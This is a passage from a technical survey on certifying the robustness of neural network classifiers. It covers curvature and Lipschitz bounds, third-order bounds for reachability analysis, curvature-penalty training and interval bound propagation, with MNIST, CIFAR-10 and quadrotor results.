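It is at least the slope at $x$ and at most the global Lipschitz constant. For tanh at $x = 2$, its value is just below 0.582. This is the slope of the steepest straight line from that point of the curve to any other, and the line is tangent to the curve near $-0.77$. The curve has slope 1 only at zero, so its average slope between $x = 2$ and any other point is less than 1.

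The same definition applied to the derivative gives an anchored curvature bound. For tanh at $x = 2$ it is about 0.498, against 0.770 globally. With a margin of $\tanh(x)$, the four constants give these radii, where the true distance is 2:

| Constant used at $x = 2$ | Value | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 1 | 0.964 |
| Anchored Lipschitz constant | 0.582 | 1.66 |
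| Global curvature bound | 0.770 | 1.49 |
| Anchored curvature bound | 0.498 | 1.83 |

For a composition, the anchored rule is

$$K_h(x) \le L_f\,K_g(x) + \|Dg(x)\|\,K_f(g(x))\,L_g(x).$$

The factor $L_g^2$ is now the product of two smaller numbers, one of which is the actual Jacobian norm at the image. In the example that gave 5, suppose $\|Dg(x)\| = 0.5$ and $L_g(x) = 1.2$. Even with the other constants left at their global values, the bound falls to $3 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1.2 = 3.3$. $L_f$ must stay global because the proof evaluates the slope of $f$ at the other input, which could be anywhere.

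In a network, anchoring helps mostly with saturated neurons, whose inputs fall on the flat parts of the activation. A tanh neuron with an input of 5 has an anchored constant of about 0.3. Entesari and colleagues report that anchoring significantly lowered both the Lipschitz and the curvature bounds on MNIST networks of several depths. But the calculation has to be repeated for every image. The constants for a single activation have no closed form, so Entesari and colleagues compute them by bisection on a grid of points and look them up as needed. A strict proof would need a small allowance for inputs that fall between grid points.

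### What the layerwise bound adds

The 2020 formula bounds one margin at a time. The layerwise bound covers the whole vector of scores, so multiplying it by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a single $K$ valid for all 45 pairs of classes in a ten-class problem. Bounding each pair separately is still possible and usually gives a tighter result.

The layerwise method needs no special treatment for residual links, which the 2020 formula doesn't cover. It also handles convolutions directly. Power iteration estimates their operator norms, and the lengths of the weight vectors are easy to compute because every position in the image uses the same filters. Entesari and colleagues say Singla and Feizi's method would have to write convolutions out as enormous matrices. That obstacle seems smaller than they suggest, since a program could run the method's recursion on absolute weights as a convolution with absolute filter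 values.

The proof of the composition rule does not use second derivatives, so the rule also covers activations whose slope has a kink, such as ELU. The slope of ELU in its usual form changes by at most 1 per unit of input, so $c = 1$.

Entesari and colleagues call their method CCRC. They compared its layerwise curvature bound with CRC's bound on one six-layer MNIST network, using the same optimisation for both, and the layerwise bound gave larger certified radii. But they had trained the network with a curvature penalty. If the penalty was their own bound, as in their CIFAR-10 experiments, training would have favoured that bound. The result doesn't show how the two bounds compare on networks trained with Singla and Feizi's penalty.

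### Hessian bounds for reachability analysis

The same bounds are also useful outside classification. Reachability analysis encloses all the outputs a network can produce from a region of inputs, such as every position and velocity a drone might currently have. Repeating this step shows whether a drone under a neural controller could ever hit an obstacle.

Sharifi and Fazlyab bound the largest value of an output $J$ over a box around a centre point. As in the curvature certificate, they use the value and gradient at the centre plus a quadratic term for the curvature. If the bound is too loose, they split the box in two and bound each half, a procedure called branch and bound. The curvature bound has a clear advantage over the Lipschitz bound when the box is small, because halving every side of the box halves the error of the Lipschitz bound but cuts the quadratic term to a quarter.

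Sharifi and Fazlyab start from Singla and Feizi's formula for bounding the Hessian but make it local. They use interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits on every neuron through the network, to find the range of each neuron's input over the box. Each neuron then gets its own limits on slope and second derivative, whereas Singla and Feizi used one maximum for the whole network. Sharifi and Fazlyab also replace the product of norms with LipLT. This gives a provable curvature bound over a neighbourhood in a deep network, which supplies the $K_R$ missing from the local certificate of Mustafa and colleagues. Sharifi and Fazlyab leave robustness to adversarial attacks for future work.

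The method was tested on a simulated quadrotor with six state variables and a tanh controller with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. At a tolerance of 0.01, the curvature-based method needed 0.93 million boxes and 386 seconds. A method based on Lipschitz constants alone needed 4.89 million boxes and 679 seconds, even though its constants came from the tighter LipSDP.

A further experiment on the quadrotor shows how much the Lipschitz constants inside the Hessian bound matter:

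| Source of the Lipschitz constants | Time to compute them | Boxes | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 0.06 s | 1.67 million | 711 s |
| Local LipLT | 0.16 s | 0.93 million | 375 s |
| LipSDP | 7.4 s | 0.46 million | 181 s |

Computing tighter constants saves several times more time than it takes here. But on a much smaller system with two state variables, LipSDP saved few boxes and more than doubled the run time.

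Depth remains a problem because it increases run time. Sharifi and Fazlyab obtained tight enclosures on random tanh networks with one, two and three hidden layers, but the run times were 0.05, 1.9 and 47.5 seconds. Rival methods that approximate each neuron with polynomials took at most 0.17 seconds on the same networks.

### Using the third derivative

The quadratic term in a curvature certificate is computed as if the margin bends at the maximum rate $K$ from the input onward. The cubic bound of Entesari and Fazlyab instead uses the actual Hessian at the input and the limit $M$ on how fast the Hessian can change.

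To derive it, return to the margin $f$, with gradient length $G$ and strongest downward curvature $\nu$ at $x$, and move a distance $s$ from $x$ in a straight line. The second derivative along the line starts no lower than $-\nu$ and falls by at most $Ms$, so it is at least $-\nu - Ms$. Integrating once shows that the slope is at least $-G - \nu s - \tfrac{1}{2}Ms^2$. Integrating again gives the cubic bound at distance $r$:

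$$f - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}\nu r^2 - \tfrac{1}{6}Mr^3.$$

This bound falls steadily as $r$ grows, so it has one positive root, which is the certified radius. Bisection finds it quickly. The bound still treats the directions of steepest descent and strongest bending as the same. Entesari and Fazlyab tried tighter numerical methods that avoid this, but found the gains modest for the extra computation.

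Using the Hessian at the input doesn't always certify a larger radius. For the margin $\tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, the downward curvature is only 0.136, but the third derivative of tanh can reach a magnitude of 2. The cubic bound certifies 1.31, less than the 1.49 from the global curvature bound, because it assumes the curvature can grow without limit. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore compute the Lipschitz, curvature and cubic bounds and keep the best one at each distance, which gives 1.49 here.

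Applying the limits $K$ and $\nu + Ms$ together does better. The curvature then grows from $\nu$ at rate $M$ until it reaches $K$ and stays there. Beyond that point the margin is at least

$$f - Gr - \tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2 + \frac{(K-\nu)^2}{2M}\,r - \frac{(K-\nu)^3}{6M^2},$$

and the certified radius for tanh rises to 1.61.

Computing $M$ takes another composition rule. For functions of one variable, the third derivative of $f(g(x))$ is $f'''g'^3 + 3f''g'g'' + f'g'''$, so

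$$M_h \le M_f L_g^3 + 3K_f L_g K_g + L_f M_g.$$

With the constants from the first example and $M_f = M_g = 1$, this gives $8 + 3 + 3 = 14$. The Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers is now cubed, so overestimating it loosens the bound even more.

For layers of many neurons, Entesari and Fazlyab prove a version that sums contributions from every neuron in the previous layer, using absolute weights. Such sums also inflate Singla and Feizi's bound in wide networks. Replacing the absolute values in the one-variable rule with operator norms would extend it to vectors without these sums. Constraining the layers also helps. For networks with Lipschitz constant 1, Wei and colleagues' third-derivative bound grows only with the square of the depth. With four standard tanh layers, it limits the change in the Hessian along any one input coordinate to about 18.7 per unit.

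### What the third-order bound costs

Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method on the quadrotor problem against the curvature-based method of Sharifi and Fazlyab, averaging over ten runs:

| Tolerance | Boxes, curvature | Boxes, third-order | Time, curvature | Time, third-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 908,000 | 119,700 | 320 s | 109 s |
| 0.001 | 1,613,000 | 434,800 | 555 s | 531 s |

At the looser tolerance, the third-order bound needed about an eighth as many boxes and a third of the time. At the stricter tolerance it still needed far fewer boxes, but the 24 seconds it saved is less than the standard deviation of either method's running time. With the third-order bound, each box took roughly three times as long to process. Entesari and Fazlyab expect higher-order information to help most on small boxes, yet the reduction in boxes was smaller at the stricter tolerance, which requires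 smaller boxes. They ran everything on a CPU, so the times could differ on a GPU.

Much of the extra time is spent on the Hessian. With six inputs, computing the whole matrix and its eigenvalues for every box was fastest. An MNIST image would require a 784 × 784 matrix. For large inputs, the paper suggests estimating the largest eigenvalue by power iteration, but the estimate would again need a correction before it could be used safely in a proof. If every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, the cubic term also becomes $\tfrac{1}{6}Mn^{3/2}\varepsilon^3$ for $n$ pixels, and $n^{3/2}$ is 21,952 for an MNIST digit.

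Wei and colleagues got faster results by running a similar method on a GPU. They verified Lyapunov functions, whose steady decrease along every trajectory proves that a controller is stable. For a pole balancing on a cart, with a four-layer network, their method checked that the function is positive in 0.5 seconds. α,β-CROWN, a leading bound-propagation verifier, took 7.7 seconds, and the general-purpose solver dReal didn't finish within an hour. But for a robot arm with eight state variables, checking the decrease took their method 9.5 hours even with a two-layer network.

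The number of inputs is the main obstacle to using branch and bound on images. According to the worst-case analysis of Wei and colleagues, making the tolerance ten times stricter multiplies the number of boxes by up to $10^n$ with Lipschitz bounds and by up to $10^{n/2}$ with curvature bounds. For six inputs, these factors are a million and a thousand. For 784 pixels, both are far too large to be practical, so an image certificate has to succeed on the whole neighbourhood without splitting it.

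## Training with the curvature bound as a penalty

A certificate that has to cover an image's whole neighbourhood at once needs a small curvature bound, and ordinary training doesn't produce one in networks with more than two layers. Singla and Feizi therefore make the bound part of what training minimises. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$ and runner-up $t$, their loss is

$$\ell(x, y) + \gamma\,K(W, y, t).$$

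The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The bound $K$ depends on the weights $W$ and on the two classes, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily the bound counts in the loss. Most of the experiments use $\gamma = 0.01$.

### Differentiating the bound

Training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss, so $K$ needs a derivative too. Theorem 4 builds $K$ from absolute values, matrix products and operator norms. Standard software at the time could differentiate everything except the operator norm, so Singla and Feizi wrote that part themselves. Let $v$ be the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $u$ the unit vector in the direction of $Wv$. Then $\|W\| = u^\top W v$, and

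$$\nabla_W \|W\| = u v^\top.$$

A small change to the entry $W_{ij}$ changes the norm by about $u_i v_j$ times as much. The vectors $u$ and $v$ also turn a little, but they already maximise $u^\top W v$, so turning them has no first-order effect. For the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(1, 2)$, both vectors are $(0, 1)$, and the gradient has a 1 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 reduces the matrix's 2 to 1.9 and doesn't change its other entries. Repeated steps shrink the largest singular value until it equals the second largest.

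Power iteration finds $u$ and $v$. The weights hardly change in one training step, so a single iteration starting from the previous step's vectors is enough to update $u$ and $v$.

Even a small $\gamma$ has a large effect on training because of how $K$ depends on the weights. Every term in Theorem 4 contains the square of the first layer's norm, so reducing that norm by 1% reduces $K$ by about 2%. In a four-layer network with $K = 343{,}582$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, this lowers the penalty by about 69. Guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of 2.3, so the penalty dominates the loss. At $K = 10$, the same 1% reduction lowers the penalty by 0.002, and what the network learns again depends mostly on the cross-entropy.

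### Training on the worst nearby point

Curvature-based Robust Training (CRT) keeps the penalty and also replaces each training image with a perturbed one, which it finds with Singla and Feizi's attack optimisation. If the solution lies exactly at the chosen radius from the original image, it is provably the worst point within that radius.

Training with the curvature penalty increased the share of MNIST images for which a provably worst point was found at radius 0.5. Without the penalty, the share was 5% for two-layer networks and zero for three- and four-layer networks. With a penalty weight of $\gamma = 0.01$, it was 100% for two layers, 45% for three and 24% for four. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.03 for three layers and 0.06 for four brought both to 100%.

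A large $K$ makes the attack weak as well as unproven. In the deeper networks, the attacked image $x$ satisfies $x - x_0 = -\nabla f(x)/\eta$ with $\eta \ge K$, so its distance from the original image $x_0$ is at most the largest gradient length divided by $K$. With $K = 343{,}582$ and a gradient of length 10, the image moves by less than 0.00003, and training on the attacked image is almost the same as standard training.

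The results fit this explanation. With no penalty, switching from clean to perturbed images raised accuracy under PGD by 20 points in two-layer sigmoid networks and 5 in three-layer ones, but made no difference in four-layer ones. In tanh networks, the gains were 16, 9 and 6 points respectively. The 6-point gain is surprisingly large for a network whose bound ended at 37 million, but $K$ was probably much smaller early in training. CRT therefore needs the penalty even to generate useful training images.

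### Rewarding the radius or penalising one global bound

The closed-form radius allows a more direct approach, which Entesari and colleagues describe. Instead of penalising $K$, one can reward the certified radius $r(x)$ itself by adding

$$\lambda\, e^{-r(x)}$$

to the loss of each correctly classified image. The exponential gives most of the reward for enlarging small radii. This term also takes account of the margin and the gradient, whereas a penalty on $K$ leaves them to the cross-entropy. It has another advantage: halving all the output weights halves $K$ without changing any radius, so it lowers the penalty on $K$ but earns no reward here.

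Training with these radii takes a lot of computation, because computing each radius requires a gradient for every rival class, and training must then differentiate through those gradients. Entesari and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a single curvature bound for the whole vector of scores. This bound doesn't depend on the image or the classes, and it is especially quick to compute if the network is built from layers with a Lipschitz constant of 1. They used this global penalty with a modified cross-entropy in their CIFAR-10 experiments.

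A bound on the whole score vector can penalise weights that have no effect on predictions. Opazo shows this for a different curvature measure, computed from a network's last layer. Adding the same vector to every class's output weights raises all the scores equally, so the predicted probabilities stay the same, but the measure can grow without limit. Setting one class's weights to zero, a standard convention, doubled the measure on average compared with centred weights. The global bound of Entesari and colleagues has the same problem when the last layer is unconstrained. Subtracting the average output row from every row before computing the bound would fix this. Singla and Feizi's $K$ avoids the problem because it uses only the difference between two rows, where the added vector cancels.

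### Results on MNIST

Singla and Feizi trained sigmoid networks with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer and certified their predictions against the runner-up class. Accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy both use a radius of 0.5, and the mean radius is taken over 150 correctly classified images.

| Layers | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy | Mean certified radius |
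|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 98.37% | 76.28% | 54.17% | 0.485 |
| 2 | Penalty, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 98.08% | 88.82% | 83.53% | 0.847 |
| 2 | CRT, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 98.57% | 96.28% | 95.59% | 1.547 |
| 3 | Standard | 98.37% | 85.19% | 0% | 0.069 |
| 3 | Penalty, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 97.71% | 91.49% | 88.33% | 1.078 |
| 3 | CRT, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 98.23% | 95.70% | 94.99% | 1.241 |
| 4 | Standard | 98.39% | 83.27% | 0% | 0.005 |
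| 4 | Penalty, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 97.41% | 91.71% | 89.61% | 1.053 |
| 4 | CRT, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 97.83% | 94.65% | 93.41% | 1.062 |

(Singla and Feizi give two sets of figures for the three-layer CRT network. One table lists a clean accuracy of 97.23% and a mean radius of 1.078, but that radius repeats the entry for the penalty alone. The values in their other tables, 98.23% and 1.241, are more likely to be right.)

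The penalty alone raises the deeper networks from no certificates at this radius to almost 90% certified accuracy, while lowering clean accuracy by at most one percentage point. Adding the perturbed images raises certified accuracy further and recovers some of the lost clean accuracy. With four layers, adding them hardly changes the mean radius, so the extra certificates probably come from images whose radii were just below 0.5.

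These gains reflect more robust networks as well as a tighter bound. Accuracy under PGD, which does not use $K$, also rose, by 8 points for the four-layer network. That network's mean radius under CROWN, a certificate that encloses each neuron's activation between simpler functions, rose from 0.195 to 0.406. By these measures, though, the improvement is far smaller than the jump from 0% to 89.61% suggests.

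### The effect of a larger penalty

Singla and Feizi repeated their comparison of observed curvature with the computed bound on four-layer sigmoid networks trained with CRT at several values of $\gamma$. Accuracy under PGD and certified accuracy are again measured at radius 0.5.

| $\gamma$ | Largest observed curvature | Computed bound $K$ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
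|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.0 | 343,582 | 98.22% | 83.04% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.68 | 10.2 | 97.83% | 94.65% | 93.41% |
| 0.03 | 1.01 | 4.96 | 97.07% | 93.52% | 92.65% |
| 0.05 | 0.79 | 3.42 | 96.38% | 92.29% | 91.33% |
| 0.07 | 0.66 | 2.69 | 96.08% | 91.83% | 90.67% |

Going from no penalty to $\gamma = 0.01$ cuts the observed curvature about 50-fold and the bound about 34,000-fold. The bound falls much more because the penalty acts directly on the weight norms and absolute weights that make it loose. This brings the bound down from nearly 4,000 times the observed curvature to about six times. At the same $\gamma$, the ratio is 4.4 for three layers and 1.9 for two, so depth still loosens the bound, but far less than without the penalty.

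The best $\gamma$ depends on the radius one wants to certify. Raising $\gamma$ above 0.01 lowers all three accuracies at radius 0.5. It helps only at larger radii, because the curvature term $\tfrac{1}{2}Kr^2$ grows with the square of the distance. With $K = 10.2$, that term subtracts 1.3 from the margin at radius 0.5 and 12.8 at radius 1.58. With $K = 2.69$, it subtracts only 3.4 at radius 1.58. In four-layer softplus networks, raising $\gamma$ from 0.01 to 0.07 increased certified accuracy at radius 1.58 from 6.25% to 53.19%, while clean accuracy fell from 97.80% to 95.60%.

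Increasing $\gamma$ also stops helping beyond a certain point. In four-layer sigmoid networks trained on clean images, the mean certified radius rose from 1.05 at $\gamma = 0.01$ to 1.36 at 0.05, then fell to 1.28 at 0.07. A smaller $K$ can't enlarge a radius if the margin shrinks too quickly with it.

### Networks that resist attacks but get no certificates

Singla and Feizi also applied CRC to sigmoid networks trained with two kinds of adversarial training, neither of which used a curvature penalty. One trains on images perturbed by PGD. The other, TRADES, also trains the network to give similar outputs before and after the perturbation.

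| Layers | Training | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy (CRC) | Mean radius, CRC | Mean radius, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | PGD | 96.26% | 93.37% | 0.827 | 0.376 |
| 2 | TRADES | 96.76% | 95.13% | 0.923 | 0.414 |
| 3 | PGD | 96.14% | 0% | 0.073 | 0.296 |
| 3 | TRADES | 96.79% | 0% | 0.091 | 0.306 |
| 4 | PGD | 96.26% | 0% | 0.007 | 0.254 |
| 4 | TRADES | 96.67% | 0% | 0.006 | 0.261 |

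The zeros do not show that the networks are fragile. Adding a third layer lowers certified accuracy from above 93% to zero but barely changes accuracy under PGD. CROWN's results are stronger evidence because they are proofs about the same networks. CROWN's mean certified radius for the four-layer network trained with PGD is almost 40 times CRC's, so that network is provably more robust than CRC can certify.

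Adversarial training tends to lower curvature near the data. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images before and after adversarial fine-tuning, and found a strong decrease on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. But the bound $K$ is computed from the weights alone and has to hold for every possible input. Nothing in PGD training or TRADES keeps the relevant products of weights small, so the network can be nearly linear around real images and still have a very large $K$.

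CRT networks are slightly less accurate than TRADES networks under known attacks, but many of their predictions come with proofs of robustness. With four layers, CRT's accuracy under PGD is 94.65%, compared with 96.67% for TRADES, and its clean accuracy is one point lower. CRT has a certificate against the runner-up class for 93.41% of test images. A stronger attack than PGD could lower the TRADES figure.

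### A small test on CIFAR-10

Singla and Feizi tried the penalty without CRT on CIFAR-10. They used the same kind of fully connected sigmoid network, which is poorly suited to colour photographs. At radius 0.5, setting $\gamma = 0.01$ raised certified accuracy from 14.10% to 26.50% with two layers, from 0% to 18.28% with three, and from 0% to 21.07% with four.

Clean accuracy fell by 0.8 points with two layers but rose by about two points in the deeper networks, where the penalty may have reduced overfitting. None of these networks classified much more than half of the images correctly, whereas a standard convolutional network reaches about 95%. The four-layer network kept 40.10% accuracy under PGD, nearly twice its certified accuracy. On MNIST, with the same penalty, the two accuracies differed by only two points. The experiment shows that the penalty works on a second kind of image, but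 it did not test the penalty in a classifier accurate enough to be useful.

### Penalising an estimate instead of a bound

Several other methods penalise curvature without bounding it. They measure it at the training images, which is easier in a large network but doesn't limit the curvature anywhere else.

CURE, the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian. Computing this sum exactly would take too long, so CURE compares two gradients a short distance $h$ apart in a direction $z$:

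$$\frac{1}{h^2}\,\|\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\|^2.$$

Only a few eigenvalues of the Hessian tend to be large, so CURE uses directions known to have high curvature instead of random ones. It compares gradients at points a finite distance apart, which also makes it usable with ReLU networks.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, CURE raised a residual network's accuracy under PGD attack from 0% to 36.3%, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. In a wider network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call CURE's results comparable to adversarial training's, which is generous for the smaller network, where CURE was 7.4 points lower. The results do support their main argument that lower curvature is a cause of adversarial training's success, not just a side effect of the training.

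A penalty of this kind can be zero for a fragile prediction. The earlier margin, $1 - 10\max(0, x - 0.5)$, has the same gradient at $x = 0$ and $x = 0.4$, so the penalty at $x = 0$ with $h = 0.4$ is zero, but the prediction flips at $x = 0.6$.

Mustafa and colleagues penalise the gradient and the Hessian's operator norm for every rival class. To estimate the norm, they use ten steps of gradient ascent to search for the unit vector $v$ that maximises $\|\nabla^2 f(x)\,v\|$. Each step needs only a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation. They then hold $v$ fixed and differentiate with respect to the weights, for the same reason that the gradient of a matrix's operator norm is $uv^\top$, where $u$ and $v$ are the matrix's top left and right singular vectors.

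Training uses only the curvature at the image, and the ascent may underestimate even that, so they report accuracy under attack rather than certificates. On the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, their method did better than penalising gradients alone but worse than adversarial training for perturbations up to size 4. On MNIST, it differed from the gradient penalty only for perturbations larger than 4.

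Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, come closer to a penalty on a bound. They begin with the problem of scale: multiplying the scores by a constant changes the Hessian but doesn't make the network any less linear. Their remedy is normalised curvature, the Hessian's operator norm divided by the length of the gradient plus a small constant. They limit it with three changes to the network:

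- Linear and convolutional layers have an operator norm of exactly 1.
- Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature by its typical spread, has an adjustable upper limit $c$ on its Lipschitz constant.
- The activation is a shifted softplus, $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{\beta x}}{2}$, with a trainable sharpness $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero it becomes the straight line $x/2$, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches ReLU.

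The training penalty is a weighted sum of the $\beta$ values and the logarithms of the $c$ values. Srinivas and colleagues derive a bound on normalised curvature from the same quantities, but they don't penalise it directly because the product of the $c$ values grows exponentially with depth.

Using that bound in a proof also requires an extra assumption to rule out gradients that cancel, because the bound combines the layers' curvatures without allowing for them. For example, $\mathrm{softplus}(x) + \mathrm{softplus}(-x)$ has slope 0 and second derivative 0.5 at $x = 0$, so its normalised curvature there is 0.5 divided by the small constant, which can exceed any fixed bound built from the layers. Srinivas and colleagues report lower measured curvature, more stable gradients and better resistance to attacks with similar clean accuracy, and none of these results depends on the bound. They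 don't report certified accuracy, but a low-curvature network of this kind could still receive certificates, because its activations are smooth and one can compute an ordinary $K$ from its weights.

A provable bound on the wrong Hessian doesn't give a certificate either. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, bound the cross-entropy of a perturbed image using its Hessian with respect to the scores, whose norm never exceeds ½. If $s(x)$ is the vector of scores and $g$ the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to those scores, then

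$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + g^\top\big(s(x+\delta) - s(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{4}\|s(x+\delta) - s(x)\|^2.$$

This holds for every perturbation $\delta$, but it doesn't limit how much the scores can change. You and Lee evaluate it at the perturbation found by a fast attack and minimise the result. The method improved robustness to attacks, but a certificate would also need a bound on how much the scores can change over the whole neighbourhood.

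Researchers also use curvature penalties to stabilise attributions, which show which parts of an image a prediction depends on. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) compares an explicit penalty with a method that controls curvature through the learning rate. These two methods produced the most sharply localised attention patterns, but the explicit penalty took substantially more computation.

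The estimates have the practical advantage of working in the large convolutional networks that people use for images. A provable bound supports a stronger claim, which covers every perturbation below a stated size, but Singla and Feizi demonstrated such a bound only on small fully connected networks.

### Whether less curvature always helps

The activation study by Yu and colleagues seems to show that lower curvature does not always improve robustness. On CIFAR-10, their adjustable activations reached about 54.5% to 54.8% accuracy under AutoAttack when the second derivative peaked at 7, within their best range of 4 to 10. GELU, Swish and ELU, whose second derivatives peak at 1 or less, reached 51.69%, 48.08% and 43.11%. ReLU, whose second derivative is unbounded at zero, reached 51.37%.

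Yu and colleagues measured curvature in the weights, so their results don't show that curvature in the input is good for robustness. They measured only the diagonal of the weight Hessian, in networks trained without adversarial examples. With one run per setting, small differences between activations may be noise.

An activation's sharpness also doesn't determine how sharply a network's output bends. If a fully connected network uses the scaled softplus $\frac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+e^{\alpha z})$, we can replace it with ordinary softplus, multiply the first layer's weights and all the hidden biases by $\alpha$, and divide the output weights by $\alpha$. The new network computes exactly the same function, and Theorem 4 gives it the same $K$. A sharper activation therefore changes where training starts and which weights are easy to reach, but not which functions such a network can represent. The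 residual networks in the study are more complicated, but their weights can probably compensate for much of the change too.

Singla and Feizi's measurements are more relevant because they concern curvature with respect to the input. As $\gamma$ rose from 0.01 to 0.07, the largest curvature observed in the four-layer CRT networks fell from 1.68 to 0.66, and their accuracy under PGD fell from 94.65% to 91.83%. Reducing curvature helped a great deal at first, but reducing it further lowered accuracy even under attack. A network with no curvature can separate the classes only with flat boundaries.

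## Certified accuracy compared with interval bound propagation

When Singla and Feizi introduced CRT in 2020, other methods could already train provably robust networks. The best known was interval bound propagation (IBP), which needs no second derivatives and works with ReLU. Singla and Feizi report that CRT certifies more images than CROWN-IBP and COAP, two methods they call IBP-based. CROWN-IBP uses intervals, but COAP is not based on IBP. Both were developed mainly for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, whereas the comparison uses $\ell_2$.

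### Passing intervals through a network

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018), Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues turned interval bound propagation (IBP), an older idea from interval arithmetic, into a practical way to train image classifiers. If each pixel $x_i$ may change by up to $\varepsilon$, IBP starts with the interval from $x_i - \varepsilon$ to $x_i + \varepsilon$ for every pixel. It then computes an interval for every neuron, one layer at a time.

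For a linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$, let $\mu$ hold the centres of the incoming intervals and $r$ their half-widths. The outgoing intervals have

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

IBP multiplies the input half-widths by the absolute values of the weights because each input may be at whichever end of its interval is worse. For an increasing activation such as ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

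Interval bound propagation gives every output score a lower and an upper limit. It certifies the prediction if the lower limit for the correct class is above the upper limits for all the others. Gowal and colleagues tighten this test by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction that gives the margin between two scores. Suppose a neuron $h$ between 0 and 1 produces the score $2h$ for the correct class and $h$ for another. Bounding the scores separately gives intervals of 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, which allow a margin as low as −1. Merging the steps gives a margin of $h$, which is never negative.

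In the earlier layers, IBP ignores that different neurons depend on the same pixels. For example, if two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each within ±0.1, neurons that compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each have an interval of ±0.2, which is exact. If the next layer adds them, the true result is $2x_1$, which is within ±0.2, but IBP gives ±0.4. Reaching 0.4 would require $x_2$ to be 0.1 in the first neuron and −0.1 in the second.

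When there is no such dependence, IBP can be exact. For the margin $\tanh(x)$ at $x = 2$, the lower end of the interval is $\tanh(2 - \varepsilon)$, so IBP certifies the full distance of 2 to the decision boundary. The closed-form curvature radius was 1.49.

For training, Gowal and colleagues build a set of worst-case scores from the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for the rest. If the correct score lies between 3 and 5 and a rival's between 1 and 2, the worst-case scores are 3 and 2. The loss is

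$$\kappa\,\ell(\text{actual scores}) + (1-\kappa)\,\ell(\text{worst-case scores}),$$

where $\ell$ is cross-entropy. Training starts with $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. It then lowers $\kappa$, typically to ½, and slowly raises $\varepsilon$, because the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the second term would otherwise swamp everything else.

IBP gives loose bounds for most networks, but training a network with IBP tightens them. Gowal and colleagues raised the best certified accuracy for a single MNIST network from 80.68% to 91.95% at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, and for CIFAR-10 from 21.78% to 32.04% at $\varepsilon = 8/255$. They obtained these figures with an exact solver wherever it finished in time. On a reduced version of ImageNet with a thousand classes, they certified 6.13% of images at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, which is low but far above the 0.1% accuracy of always predicting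 the same class.

### Enclosing activations between straight lines

CROWN keeps track of the dependence on the pixels. It first finds a range for each neuron's input and encloses the activation, over that range, between two straight lines. It then starts from the margin and substitutes the lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the perturbation $\delta$ is left:

$$f(x+\delta) \ge a^\top\delta + c.$$

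The smallest value of the right-hand side is $c - \varepsilon\|a\|_1$ if every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, and $c - \rho\|a\|_2$ if the whole perturbation has $\ell_2$ norm at most $\rho$.

If a ReLU follows each of the two neurons in the example and the results are added, the true sum lies between 0 and 0.2, but IBP gives 0 to 0.4. On the range ±0.2, a ReLU never exceeds the line $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 0.1$. Adding the two lines gives $\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) + 0.2 = x_1 + 0.2$, which is at most 0.3. The $x_2$ terms cancel, and the remaining error comes from bounding each ReLU by a line.

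COAP (convex outer adversarial polytope) encloses each ReLU's graph over the neuron's range in the smallest possible triangle. The outputs that these triangles allow form a polytope, a region with flat sides, which contains every output the real network can produce. Finding the lowest margin in the polytope is a linear program. Any feasible solution of the dual problem gives a valid lower bound on that margin, so COAP can use one that is quick to compute. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) introduced the method and certified 94.18% of MNIST test images at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

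Neither kind of bound is always better. COAP's quick solution amounts to using a lower line parallel to the upper one. In the example, the lower line is $\tfrac{1}{2}z$, so the sum of the two ReLUs is at least $x_1$, which is at least −0.1. IBP gives the exact lower bound, 0, because it keeps each ReLU's lower bound from going below 0.

After training, that difference can become enormous. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks with IBP and then certified them in three ways:

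| Dataset and change per pixel | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN | Certified by COAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 94.17% | 92.95% | 91.10% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 89.32% | 34.74% | 2.23% |
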